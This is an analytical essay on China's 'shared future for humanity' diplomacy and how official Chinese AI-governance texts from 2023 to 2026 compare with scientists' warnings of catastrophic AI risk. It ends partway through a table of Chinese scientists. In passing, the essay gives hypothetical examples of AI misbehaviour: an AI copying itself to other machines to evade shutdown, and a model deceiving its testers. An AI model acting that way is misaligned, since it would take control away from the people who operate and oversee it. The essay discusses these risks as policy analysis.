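# China's "shared future for humanity" language and the idea of AI as a threat to all humanity

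## China's "shared future" slogan and the scientists' warning of a shared threat

Chinese officials present artificial intelligence as a matter for all humanity. They link it to "a community with a shared future for humanity", a phrase that has been central to Chinese diplomacy for more than a decade, and since July 2026 President Xi Jinping has also spoken publicly of preventing "loss of control" over AI. Scientists who warn about advanced AI use similar-sounding language. They believe the technology could kill vast numbers of people, or even cause human extinction, and that rival states therefore have a common interest in limiting it.

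The phrase "shared future for humanity" comes from the Chinese Communist Party's foreign policy and is older than the present alarm about AI. The warning that AI could threaten all humanity comes from computer scientists and some of the companies that build AI systems. When Chinese leaders combine the two, they may share the scientists' concern, be trying to gain ground on the United States, or both.

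### The slogan

The Chinese phrase is 人类命运共同体 (*renlei mingyun gongtongti*), literally "a community of shared human destiny". Official English versions vary. Translators of Xi's early speeches wrote "community of common destiny", while *Xi Jinping Attends General Debate of 70th Session* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "Community of Shared Mankind Destiny". Officials now prefer "shared future" because "destiny" in English suggests a future that nobody can change.

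The phrase predates Xi. His predecessor, Hu Jintao, spoke in 2007 of the common destiny of mainland China and Taiwan. Hu extended the phrase to all humankind in half a sentence of his report to the Party congress in November 2012. In the bilingual text of China Daily's *Continuing to Promote the Noble Cause of Peace and Development of Mankind* (2012), Hu calls for more awareness that human beings share a common destiny, and says that a country pursuing its own interests should accommodate the legitimate concerns of others.

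Under Xi the half-sentence grew into a doctrine. In Moscow, on his first foreign trip as president, he still used it as a description. *Follow the Trend of the Times and Promote Peace and Development* (Xi, 2013) said countries depended on each other so much that humankind had "increasingly emerged as a community of common destiny". Two years later, his UN General Assembly speech, *Working Together to Forge a New Partnership of Win-win Cooperation* (Xi, 2015), turned it into a programme, calling for partnerships between equals, shared security, development that benefits everyone, exchange between civilizations and care for the environment. In Geneva in January 2017 he recast these as five goals for the world.

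The Party added the phrase to its own constitution that October. The Chinese Communist Party's *2017 Resolution on Amending the CCP Constitution* (2017) puts it in the same list as the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces. The National People's Congress' *2018 Amendment to the Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) added it to the preamble of the state constitution, one sentence before China's opposition to "imperialism, hegemonism and colonialism". Xi has since built initiatives on it for global development, security, civilization and, most recently, governance. According to Xinhua's *White paper highlights China's contribution to promoting global governance* (2026), a government white paper of June 2026 again presents China as the phrase's champion.

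China uses the slogan mostly to call for a certain kind of relation between states. Sovereign equality comes first. In *Towards a Community of Shared Future for Mankind*, delivered in Geneva, Xi (2017) defined it to mean that no one may interfere in a country's internal affairs and that each country chooses its own social system. He called development "the top priority for all countries". Common security, in his account, means that no state can make itself safe by making others unsafe, and that states should form partnerships and avoid alliances. He also rejected dominance "by just one or a few countries" and promised that China would never seek hegemony.

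The longest official account, *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), from China's State Council Information Office, is blunter about who it sees as obstructing that future. It never names the United States, but it condemns "certain countries" that seek supremacy and attacks the policy of a "small yard, high fence", American officials' term for tight controls on a few sensitive technologies. It discusses AI in two short passages. One lists weak governance of AI among the world's problems, next to the digital divide. The other, in a chapter on economic globalization, calls for rules that "guard the red line of human security" and balance the interests of all countries, especially developing ones. The opening paragraph asks whether human civilization can survive its present crises, but the paper does not connect that question to AI.

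Supporters see the slogan as a defence of the United Nations and a fairer deal for the Global South, the developing countries among which China counts itself. Thomson (2017), then president of the UN General Assembly, thanked Xi on its behalf for an "inspirational statement" in *High Level Meeting on 'Building the Community of Common Destiny of Mankind'*. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) is less enthusiastic, but it also finds that the appeal to representation answers genuine grievances, since developing countries have long complained that richer ones write the rules.

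Some critics object to the slogan's emphasis on sovereignty. Worden (2017) described a statement on human rights, made under the slogan's name on behalf of 140 countries, whose main points were respect for sovereign equality and a warning against "politicizing" rights. David Bandurski of the China Media Project concluded that the whole concept rests on putting national sovereignty above human rights. The historian Steve Tsang sees in the slogan a world order with China at the centre. India, the United States and other countries resisted Chinese efforts to write the phrase into UN resolutions, arguing that one country's political ideology did not belong there.

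Supporters and critics of the "shared future" slogan disagree less about its meaning than one might expect, since both take non-interference to be its core. That principle will appeal to a government that resents foreign criticism and alarm a human rights lawyer.

### The scientists' warning

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which was deliberately kept to one sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. On the statement's web page, the organizers explain that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organizers wanted experts who had such concerns to know how many others shared them.

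More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The first signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind come next. The Decoder's *Existential risk* reports that leading AI scientists in China also signed, so the warning did not come only from the West.

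The sentence reflects what can be called the shared-threat framing, the idea that advanced AI endangers all of humanity, so even rivals gain by limiting the danger. Extinction is the extreme case of *catastrophic risk*, the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Such harm can come through misuse. For example, someone might use step-by-step help from an AI model to make a dangerous virus that they could not otherwise make. It can also come through *loss of control* (失控, *shikong*), in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. An AI program that runs a company's computers might, for instance, copy itself to machines elsewhere when its operators try to shut it down, and keep working from the copies they fail to find. That need not kill anyone, but the scientists fear the same thing happening with a far more capable system that has goals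 its makers did not intend.

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability at a given time. Most worries about loss of control concern these models or their successors. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer cannot then recall them, which makes misuse harder to stop.

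### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

The international relations scholars Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, of the Copenhagen School, developed a theory about claims of this sort in the 1990s and called it *securitization*. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they rejected the idea that security is simply an objective condition and studied how people turn an issue into an urgent threat by how they speak about it.

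In securitization, a speaker with some authority, the "securitizing actor", presents something as a danger to the survival of a "referent object", such as a state, a people or the climate. If the audience accepts the claim, it also accepts measures that ordinary rules would forbid. E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes the 1998 formula, in which issues must be "staged as existential threats to a referent object by a securitizing actor". The theory describes what speakers do with a danger, whether or not it is real, so it can't be used to judge how dangerous AI is.

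On the day the extinction statement was released, Xi chaired a national security meeting in Beijing that also discussed AI, according to the Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023). The participants spoke of the need to "safeguard political security" and to improve the security governance of internet data and AI. The statement's signatories and the Chinese officials both treated AI as a security matter, but the signatories wanted to protect the human species, while the published wording suggests the officials wanted to protect the Chinese state and the Party's control of it.

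Such cases are harder to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Chinese speakers use it for food that is safe to eat and for a national grain supply that will not run out. When an official calls for AI *anquan*, a translator has to choose, and an English reader may see "AI safety", the scientists' term, where the official had censorship or cyberattacks in mind. A translator can just as easily write "AI security" when the official meant the dangers that scientists warn about.

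Buzan and Wæver had earlier argued that securitization works best at the middle level of world politics, between states and similar groups. States readily cast each other as threats, but it is much harder to find an audience for a danger to the whole international system. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), they asked whether they had underrated the larger scale. They used the word *macrosecuritization* for claims big enough to draw many smaller conflicts into one frame, as the Cold War did.

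Climate change is a discouraging precedent. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* describes the attempt to frame it as a security threat as partly successful but ultimately a failure. If AI follows the same pattern, warnings that AI endangers everyone will tend to revert to warnings about the other side's AI, in Washington as much as in Beijing.

The theory leads to three questions one can ask of any statement about AI: who is in danger, what endangers them, and what remedy is supposed to follow?

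| | Shared-future slogan | Shared-threat framing |
|---|---|---|
| **Who stands in danger?** | Humanity as a community of sovereign states, developing countries especially | Human beings everywhere, whatever their state |
| **What endangers them?** | Hegemony, rival blocs and unequal development, along with war, disease and climate change | Advanced AI, through misuse or loss of control, whoever builds it |
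| **What remedy follows?** | Equal sovereignty, non-interference, a central UN and a larger voice for the Global South | Limits on dangerous AI that rivals accept together, with some means of checking |

The bottom right-hand cell is partly inference. The 2023 signatories asked for a "global priority" but did not say what that would involve; others at the time proposed a UN treaty or a six-month pause in development. But it is hard to see how rivals could rely on each other's restraint without a way to verify it, and the columns conflict over verification. It might mean foreign inspectors in a Chinese laboratory, or at least foreign access to test results, and a doctrine of non-interference gives officials a ready reason to refuse. They could also consent to it as equals, as states do when they sign arms control treaties. The slogan is compatible with a serious agreement on AI but does not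 lead to one by itself, because a world with no hegemon and a stronger UN could still build an AI that nobody controls.

### Costly signals, and why the motives can mix

Governments can easily say things they don't mean, so people who try to read their intentions look for *costly signals*, which are statements or acts that would hurt a government that did not mean them. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be worried or unworried about AI. Suppose also that a worried government would give a speech about humanity's common danger nine times out of ten, and an unworried one would give it eight times out of ten because it sounds responsible. Hearing the speech then raises the observer's estimate that the government is worried from 50 percent to only about 53. But if half of worried governments and only a tenth of unworried ones would hold back a profitable model until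 it passed a safety test, seeing a government do that would raise the estimate from 50 percent to about 83. These figures are invented, but they show why an outsider can learn very little from even a sincere speech.

Chatham House applies a similar standard to the slogan, arguing that credibility often rests on tangible commitments. The white paper of June 2026 came with no major new money, whereas in 2015 Xi pledged a standby force of 8,000 peacekeepers and a billion dollars over ten years for a China-UN fund. Chatham House also makes the fair point that China may not want to lead as the United States did after 1945, when it paid for Europe's reconstruction, so the missing money is weak evidence of bad faith.

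Spending is evidence that a government is worried about AI only if an unworried government would avoid the expense. A state that wants influence will pay for a conference or a new international body, so China's founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026 would make sense whether or not its government feared AI. Slowing down its leading companies or letting outsiders examine their models would be stronger evidence, because China would lose influence and markets by doing so.

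*Positioning* means using language about AI risk or humanity to gain influence, markets or bargaining power over a rival. People can do this while sincerely believing in the danger they describe, so evidence of one motive is not evidence against the other. The executives who signed the extinction statement were building the technology it warned about, and they may have both feared it and wanted a say in the rules. A Chinese official can likewise fear losing control of AI and prefer a remedy that weakens American dominance. Both motives usually lead people to say the same things, so their relative importance becomes clear only when someone makes a choice that serves one at the expense of the other.

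## What China's international statements say about the dangers of AI

Between July 2023 and July 2026, Chinese officials explained the dangers of AI to foreign audiences in six main texts. They are an ambassador's statement to the UN Security Council, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 (the 2023 Initiative), a 2024 UN resolution, a vice premier's speech at Davos, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 (the Action Plan), and a speech by Xi in Shanghai.

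These texts only partly match the shared-threat framing. Chinese officials say that AI must stay under human control and that every country has a stake in its risks. But they rarely describe what would happen if people lost control, and with one possible exception, at Davos, they do not ask rival states to hold back together. The framing is clearest in the ambassador's 2023 statement and Xi's 2026 speech and weakest in the Action Plan, and it has not grown steadily stronger over time.

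### The Security Council, July 2023

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI on July 18, 2023. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, made five points, recorded in English in the Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). He first asked for ethical rules to stop AI from "running away from us like a wild horse". His second point, on safety, was closest to what the scientists had been saying. He said governments must ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that humankind can "press the pause button at critical moments". He added that machines must not kill autonomously and that leading technology companies should avoid technologies that may have serious consequences.

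Zhang's original Chinese wording is slightly stronger. In the Chinese record, the UN Security Council's *维护国际和平与安全* (2023), the button is a "stop button" (停止键) and the wild horse has slipped its reins (脱缰的野马). He wanted people to keep the ability to switch AI off in an emergency. That would not require slowing AI development, unlike the six-month pause that many researchers had called for in an open letter that March.

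Other speakers used much stronger words that day. Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, briefed the Council before Zhang spoke. He told the diplomats that there is a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations compiled by MIRI, an American nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. Mozambique's delegate proposed that governments negotiate a treaty once there was credible evidence that AI posed an existential risk. Ecuador's delegate asked how people could make sure that AI's discoveries would serve rather than destroy them. Zhang thanked Zeng for his insights but did not repeat the warning of extinction.

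China's delegate still went further than those of the other great powers in the debate. The American delegate listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks, human rights abuses and military accidents, but did not mention AI escaping human control. Russia's delegate thought the link between AI and international security rather contrived, and opposed any supranational body to oversee the technology. Judging by that morning's statements, China's government seemed closer to the scientists' views than the American or Russian government did, though not as close as Mozambique's.

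But loss of control took up only a small part of Zhang's statement. At the start he singled out one threat to peace, misuse by terrorists and extremists. His third and fourth points were mostly about access to technology. He accused "certain developed countries" of seeking "technological hegemony" and building "exclusive small clubs". In Chinese he also attacked the American policy of "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙). The UN's translators turned this into "exclusive clubs", losing a reference that any Chinese diplomat would have recognized.

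Near the end, Zhang used the shared-future slogan, saying the debate showed how important, necessary and urgent it was to build a community of a shared future for humankind. He listed China's AI policies and position papers, and invited other governments to carry out Xi's initiatives on global development, security and civilization. He did not explain what rival countries should give up for the sake of that community.

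### The 2023 Initiative and the 2024 resolution

Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in October 2023 at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023), opens with the "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" of AI and the claim that its governance "bears on the future of humanity". China's Permanent Mission to the UN (2023) soon circulated it to the General Assembly under the same title.

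The Chinese version, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), published by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, is graver. It says that AI governance bears on the *fate* of all humankind (攸关全人类命运). The slogan, which appears in the document's next paragraph, uses the same word for fate, 命运, so a Chinese reader sees a connection that is lost in the English translation. In both languages, though, the sentence is about the *governance* of AI rather than AI itself. People who fear extinction can therefore agree with it, as can people who mainly fear that a few rich countries will write all the rules.

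Human control comes up in the fifth of the eleven proposals that follow, among the duties of those who research and develop AI. They should make their systems easier to explain and predict, improve their data, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This standard is unambiguous and allows no exceptions, but it is addressed to laboratories, and governments do not commit to enforcing it on one another.

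The Global AI Governance Initiative is more combative about relations between states. It says every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others, "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures". It also calls for AI technologies to be available to the public under open-source terms.

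Some of these demands may conflict with the promise of human control. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. This matters a great deal if the model could run a cyberattack by itself, and the Initiative does not indicate where openness should stop. An equal right to develop AI raises a similar problem, since any serious limit would have to restrict what someone may develop. Governments could still agree on limits that bind all of them equally. The Initiative leaves some room for this, because China supports UN discussions about "an international institution to govern AI", but it does not say whether such an institution should be able to forbid anything.

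Two weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit, along with the United States and more than two dozen other countries. The declaration warned of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models, so MIRI reasonably counts China's signature among its promising signals. The British hosts had drafted the text, and China's government did not use the word "catastrophic" in its own 2023 Initiative.

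In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by China, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. Capacity-building means helping countries that lack engineers, computers or data, for example by training civil servants or sharing a data centre. This reasonable goal has more to do with spreading AI than with restraining it. In his Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), Xi counted the resolution among the "international public goods" that China had supplied and noted that the Assembly had adopted it by consensus. A text that all members can accept is weak evidence of how much its sponsor fears AI, though China did choose the subject.

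The China Daily article *AI is not a cake for a small group of people* (Zhang, 2024) reports that Zhang Jun's successor, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI. He also said that China opposed "discriminatory barriers".

### The "gray rhino" at Davos, January 2025

Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice premier, warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21, 2025, that the world would see a "gray rhino" if countries continued their "reckless competition" in AI. Ding is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, and heads the Party's commission on science and technology.

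A gray rhino is a large and likely danger that people see coming but ignore. By using the term, Ding implied that the danger from an AI race was already visible. According to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organization Concordia AI, he also compared safety to a car's brakes, since a driver who does not trust them can't accelerate with confidence on a highway. Ding said that China would not join in reckless competition, and he wanted the UN to play a central role in governing AI, as it had for nuclear and biological dangers. MIRI quotes him as saying that good rules would make AI a treasure cave and not a "Pandora's Box".

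This is the closest any of the six texts comes to the scientists' argument about rivalry. They argue, roughly, that each government lets its companies cut corners on safety because it fears another will build a powerful AI first, and that all of them end up facing a system none can control. This can happen even if no government wants a dangerous outcome, as long as none trusts the others to slow down. The proposed remedy is an agreement that binds them all, and Ding did ask for "robust rules".

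But "reckless competition" can also be a complaint about the United States. If China has promised not to compete recklessly, the phrase must refer to someone else, and a Chinese official might well apply it to American export controls on advanced chips. Ding also warned that AI must not become a "game for the rich". His audience could therefore hear a proposal for joint restraint, an objection to American policy, or both.

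Concordia AI reads the speech as a sign of heightened concern, but acknowledges that it fits China's usual criticism of export controls. Its best evidence is that Ding was the first senior official to apply "gray rhino" to international competition in AI, a term Chinese leaders rarely use for a specific risk. When they had used it about finance, the government had tended to act. That precedent is suggestive but applies less well to AI, because Beijing can order Chinese banks to lend less but has no authority over American laboratories. If Beijing took the warning about AI as seriously as its warnings about debt, one would look for action among Chinese companies.

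### The Action Plan, July 2025

China published the Action Plan on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), has a short preamble and 13 points. Most of them concern how to build AI, spread it and use it:

- **Points 1 to 4** call for wide adoption, innovation, uses in industry and farming, and more infrastructure, including clean power and data centres.
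- **Points 5 to 9** cover open-source software, training data, energy use, technical standards and AI in public services.
- **Point 10** is about safety.
- **Points 11 to 13** cover the UN's agreements on digital technology, help for developing countries and a role for companies and researchers.

Point 10 makes up about a tenth of the text. In it the drafters ask governments and others to:

- assess AI risks in good time, prepare measures against them, and establish a safety framework that most countries recognize;
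- manage AI by category and level of risk, and build a system for testing it;
- share information about threats and develop emergency responses;
- protect personal information and the data used to train models;
- spend more on research, apply secure development standards, and make AI safer and easier to interpret;
- make AI services traceable, so as to prevent misuse;
- set up open platforms for sharing good practice across borders.

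This is a sensible list, and many scientists who worry about extinction would support all of it. A testing system could check whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons or deceives its testers. Better interpretability, or understanding of why a model does what it does, might reveal a dangerous goal before the model could act on it. Outside point 10, the drafters also call for regular safety assessments of AI in public services, safety guidelines for open-source communities, and platforms for countries to recognize each other's safety tests.

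The English text does not say what catastrophe this work should prevent. It does not mention extinction, catastrophe or loss of control, and it omits the shared-future slogan. It also omits the promise in the 2023 Initiative that AI would "always" be under "human control". The closest terms are the "unprecedented risks and challenges" in the preamble and the aim of "controllability", but both can refer to other things. Unprecedented risks could include mass unemployment or large numbers of faked videos. Controllability (可控) can mean that people control AI, but Chinese officials also use it for political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists.

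The document sets no limit on AI development either. None of its 13 points would, for example, bar companies from releasing a model until independent testers have found that it cannot help an amateur make a deadly virus, or require international approval to train a model above a certain size. Point 2 encourages "bold experimentation" and calls for removing technology barriers. Point 5 comes closest to a restriction, calling for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology. This implies that some technology is too sensitive to share, but the document does not specify which.

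The Chinese text has the same gaps, so translation does not account for them. Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), published on the Global Times website, contains neither the slogan (人类命运共同体) nor the word for loss of control (失控). In the English version, "controllability" and "safety and controllability" translate the stock phrases 可控性 and 安全可控.

The Chinese text has a little more feeling than the English. Where the English has "global solidarity", the Chinese has 同球共济, a play on an old idiom about people helping each other because they are crossing a river in the same boat, with the boat replaced by the globe. The phrase expresses the idea of a shared danger, although the shared task is to develop AI as well as make it safe.

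The official English translation is also more positive about AI than the Chinese original. It describes AI as an international public good, while the original says only that it can be one. Sinocism (2025), a newsletter on Chinese politics, keeps this qualification in its own translation, which says AI "can also serve as" such a good.

Point 10 also shows how hard it is to translate *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. The translators wrote "safety governance framework", "data security" and "secure development standards" within a few lines, where the Chinese has *anquan* each time. In point 8 they translated it as "security" in a list of fields that need technical standards. Counting the uses of "safety" in the English text is therefore a poor way to measure China's interest in AI safety, because the count depends largely on the translators' habits.

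Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking leader, opened the conference. MIRI quotes him as wanting countries to form a global framework for AI governance with broad consensus "as soon as possible", and treats this as a promising sign. The statement conveys some urgency, but governments may want a framework quickly either because AI is dangerous or because they want to act before others settle the rules. Li also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi repeated the proposal to leaders of Asian and Pacific economies that November, and asked them to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

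The plan was an invitation to the whole world, so it is arguably the wrong place to look for a threat assessment. Governments that mainly worry about having too little AI would not have welcomed a plan full of warnings about too much. China's domestic Safety Framework had already addressed loss of control in 2024, so Chinese officials already had the term. Its omission from the plan shows what Chinese diplomats chose to present to a foreign audience, but does not show that nobody in their government was worried.

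### Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026

A year later, on July 17, 2026, Xi spoke at the same conference in person for the first time. Until then, foreigners had known his fullest remarks on AI mainly from summaries of closed Party meetings. Early in the speech he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". He then made four points, on openness and innovation, security and control, respect for different civilizations, and global governance.

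Xi gave his main warning in the second point, where he said that AI should be a trusted tool for humanity and that countries need laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency systems to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Shortly before the end, he added that AI was advancing "at a staggering speed", so governments had to improve their oversight and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

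Arcesati writes in DigiChina's collection that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI. Six months earlier, he had warned a Politburo meeting about future technologies in general. China's government had already raised the idea in 2023, when Ambassador Zhang Jun spoke of risks beyond human control. But officials in China are expected to study and apply what Xi says, while an ambassador's statement gives them little to act on.

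Arcesati thinks that Xi's phrase "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems going wrong, which would bring it close to the scientists' meaning. The earlier phrase about human control supports her reading, but the sentence itself is about oversight and governance, and it could also express a fear that regulators will lose control of a fast-moving industry. She finds another clue in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks arise within the technology, as when a model learns to deceive its testers. Secondary risks arise from its effects on the world, as when companies replace their staff with a model that does exactly what it is told. The distinction suggests that Xi may have more than misuse in mind.

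Even so, Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intended. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal had described human control more broadly, saying that people must also preserve their own judgment and power. A doctor who approves whatever a diagnostic program recommends has lost control in this broader sense, even if the program does exactly what its makers wanted. This worry is real, but it is different from the fear of a machine that resists being switched off.

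Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, focused more on where the warning came in the speech. She writes that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end or mention it briefly along with other topics, but that Xi gave it a prominent place. She calls this a subtle but meaningful shift.

In the sentence after the promise of human control, Xi said that countries should also "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and should not place one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States, but the reference was clear, since American officials justify their restrictions on selling advanced chips to China on grounds of national security. In Buzan and Wæver's terms, Xi was treating AI as a security issue on behalf of humanity while objecting to a single state doing so on its own behalf.

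These two positions are compatible, since someone can believe that AI might escape human control and also that chip controls are unfair and do nothing to prevent it. But the positions could conflict in an actual agreement. If several governments decided to sell advanced chips only to countries that let inspectors verify how the chips were used, supporters would call this a way of keeping AI under human control. A government that did not want the inspectors could quote Xi's next sentence and call the policy an abuse of national security.

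MIRI's memo quotes the words about human control and loss of control but leaves out the sentence about national security. It also quotes Zhang Jun's remark about a stop button without his attack on technological hegemony. The quotations are genuine, and MIRI openly presents them as promising signals. But without the omitted passages, the speeches sound much more like the scientists' warning than they did to the people in the hall.

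Xi's new commitments that day were all about access to AI. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, open AI application centres with six regional groupings, and let 30 countries use MAZU, a weather-warning system that may well save lives. But Xi announced nothing comparable for testing dangerous models. There was no joint laboratory, fund for safety research or promise to share test results.

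In 2023 Zhang had warned about AI using the image of a runaway wild horse. Xi now described Chinese AI as a "fine steed" that gallops "with both speed and stability". On this account, China has found a way to develop AI both quickly and safely. American companies say much the same about themselves, so it is unclear who, if anyone, should slow down.

English readers of this speech could also come away with different ideas of what troubles Xi, depending on which translation they read. In one of his opening questions, Xi asks how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official translation uses "security", while Sinocism's version of the opening, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), uses "safety".

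### What the texts echo and what they leave out

The table applies the three questions from securitization theory to each text except the 2024 resolution. The whole General Assembly adopted that resolution, so it is a poor guide to China's own view.

| | Who is in danger? | What endangers them? | What remedy follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhang Jun, July 2023** | Humankind, and developing countries in particular | Terrorist misuse, AI beyond human control, autonomous weapons and "technological hegemony" | UN-led principles, early warning, a stop button and equal access |
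| **2023 Initiative** | Humanity, and states whose sovereignty or access others threaten | "Unpredictable risks", misuse, monopolies and exclusive groups | Testing by level of risk, human control, equal rights and perhaps a UN institution |
| **Ding Xuexiang, January 2025** | All countries | Reckless competition between states | Robust rules under the UN, and benefits for poorer countries too |
| **Action Plan, July 2025** | Everyone in general terms, but mostly countries with little AI | "Unprecedented risks", misuse, weak data protection and unequal access | Testing, shared information, traceability, infrastructure and training |
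| **Xi Jinping, July 2026** | Humanity, and the Global South in particular | Misuse, loss of control, a widening divide and an overstretched idea of national security | Laws, monitoring, early warning, WAICO and a global framework based on consensus |

In most of the answers, the danger is both to humanity as a whole, as in the scientists' warning, and to developing countries that might miss out, as in the slogan. The dangers include AI itself and the conduct of powerful states. Separating the shared-threat framing into its parts shows more exactly which ones Chinese officials have adopted.

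| Part of the shared-threat framing | Nearest Chinese wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI could escape human control | "Risks beyond human control" (Zhang); "loss of control" (Xi) | How it might happen and what would follow; the Action Plan omits the subject |
| People could use AI to do enormous harm | Misuse by terrorists (Zhang and the 2023 Initiative) | Any example on the scale of an engineered pandemic |
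| The harm could be catastrophic | "Serious negative consequences" (Zhang); "Pandora's Box" (Ding) | Mass death or extinction |
| Rivals should accept limits together | The warning against "reckless competition" (Ding) | A ban, a threshold or a pause |
| Rivals need some means of checking | Platforms for recognizing each other's safety tests (Action Plan) | Inspections, or a duty to disclose results |

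China's failure to mention extinction is easier to excuse than its failure to propose limits on AI development. Diplomats of most countries avoid the word, and the American delegate in July 2023 did not even mention loss of control. A government could also take the risk very seriously and still prefer not to frighten its public or investors. But a state that wanted joint restraint would eventually have to propose limits. Ding came close when he rejected reckless competition, but he did not say what countries should refrain from building.

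The platforms for recognizing safety tests may be the most useful idea in any of these texts, though the Action Plan lists them under capacity-building, between joint laboratories and training courses. If American regulators accepted a Chinese laboratory's test results for a model, or Chinese regulators accepted an American laboratory's, the two countries could begin to verify each other's claims. They would first need to agree on which dangers to test for, which the Action Plan does not discuss.

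### Where the slogan appears

Chinese officials have attached the shared-future slogan to AI less consistently than its fame suggests. Zhang used it twice at the Security Council. It is in the second paragraph of the 2023 Initiative, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs introduced as part of an effort to advance "the vision of a community with a shared future for mankind". The Government of China's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, reprinted the Initiative in November 2025 with the slogan included. Officials had left the slogan out of the Action Plan four months earlier, but the reprint shows that they had not withdrawn it from AI diplomacy.

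The government's white papers of 2023 and June 2026 show that "shared future for humanity" remains central to Chinese diplomacy, but they are weak evidence that officials think of AI in those terms. The 2023 paper has the slogan in its title but barely discusses AI. The 2026 paper presents China as the slogan's champion, according to Xinhua, but its title, which Fudan University gives as *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*, shows that its subject is global governance in general.

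The Action Plan does not contain the slogan in either language, nor does the official English text of Xi's Shanghai speech. Xi came close when he closed by promising to help create "a brighter future for humanity". Chinese diplomats may have thought other governments would sign up more readily without a phrase that India and the United States had resisted at the UN, but that would not explain why Xi left it out of his own speech.

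The slogan is a poor indicator of how much an official text covers catastrophic risk. Zhang combined it with a clear warning about control. The 2023 Initiative includes it but has only a single clause on human control. Xi left it out of the speech in which he first spoke publicly about losing control of AI.

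## How Chinese scientists' warnings reached the leadership

Some of China's leading computer scientists began warning that people could lose control of AI about five years before Xi did. Several of them advise the government or run laboratories that it backs, so he may have got the idea from them. Outsiders can check who sat on which committee, who lectured to the Politburo (the Party's two dozen top officials) and when a phrase first appeared in an official text. But nobody has published what the scientists told Xi in private or what persuaded him, so it is an inference that their warnings led to his speeches.

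### The scientists and their posts

Professors have more influence on AI policy in China than company executives do. Matt Sheehan, who studies the subject at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able than American ones to shape public debate. Four academics stand out for their warnings about catastrophic risk:

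| | Main posts | Warnings signed or co-written |
|---|---|---|
| **Andrew Yao** (姚期智) | Head of the College of AI at Tsinghua University; China's only Turing Award winner | A 2023 article on extreme AI risks, with Hinton and Bengio; statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that he helps to convene |
| **Xue Lan** (薛澜) | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance; adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; has chaired the science ministry's committee on AI governance | The same article; two of the first three statements from the Dialogues |
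| **Zeng Yi** (曾毅) | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; member of a national committee on AI governance; director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction |
| **Zhang Ya-Qin** (张亚勤) | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of the technology company Baidu; senior adviser to an international scientific report on AI safety | The Dialogues' statement of March 2024 |

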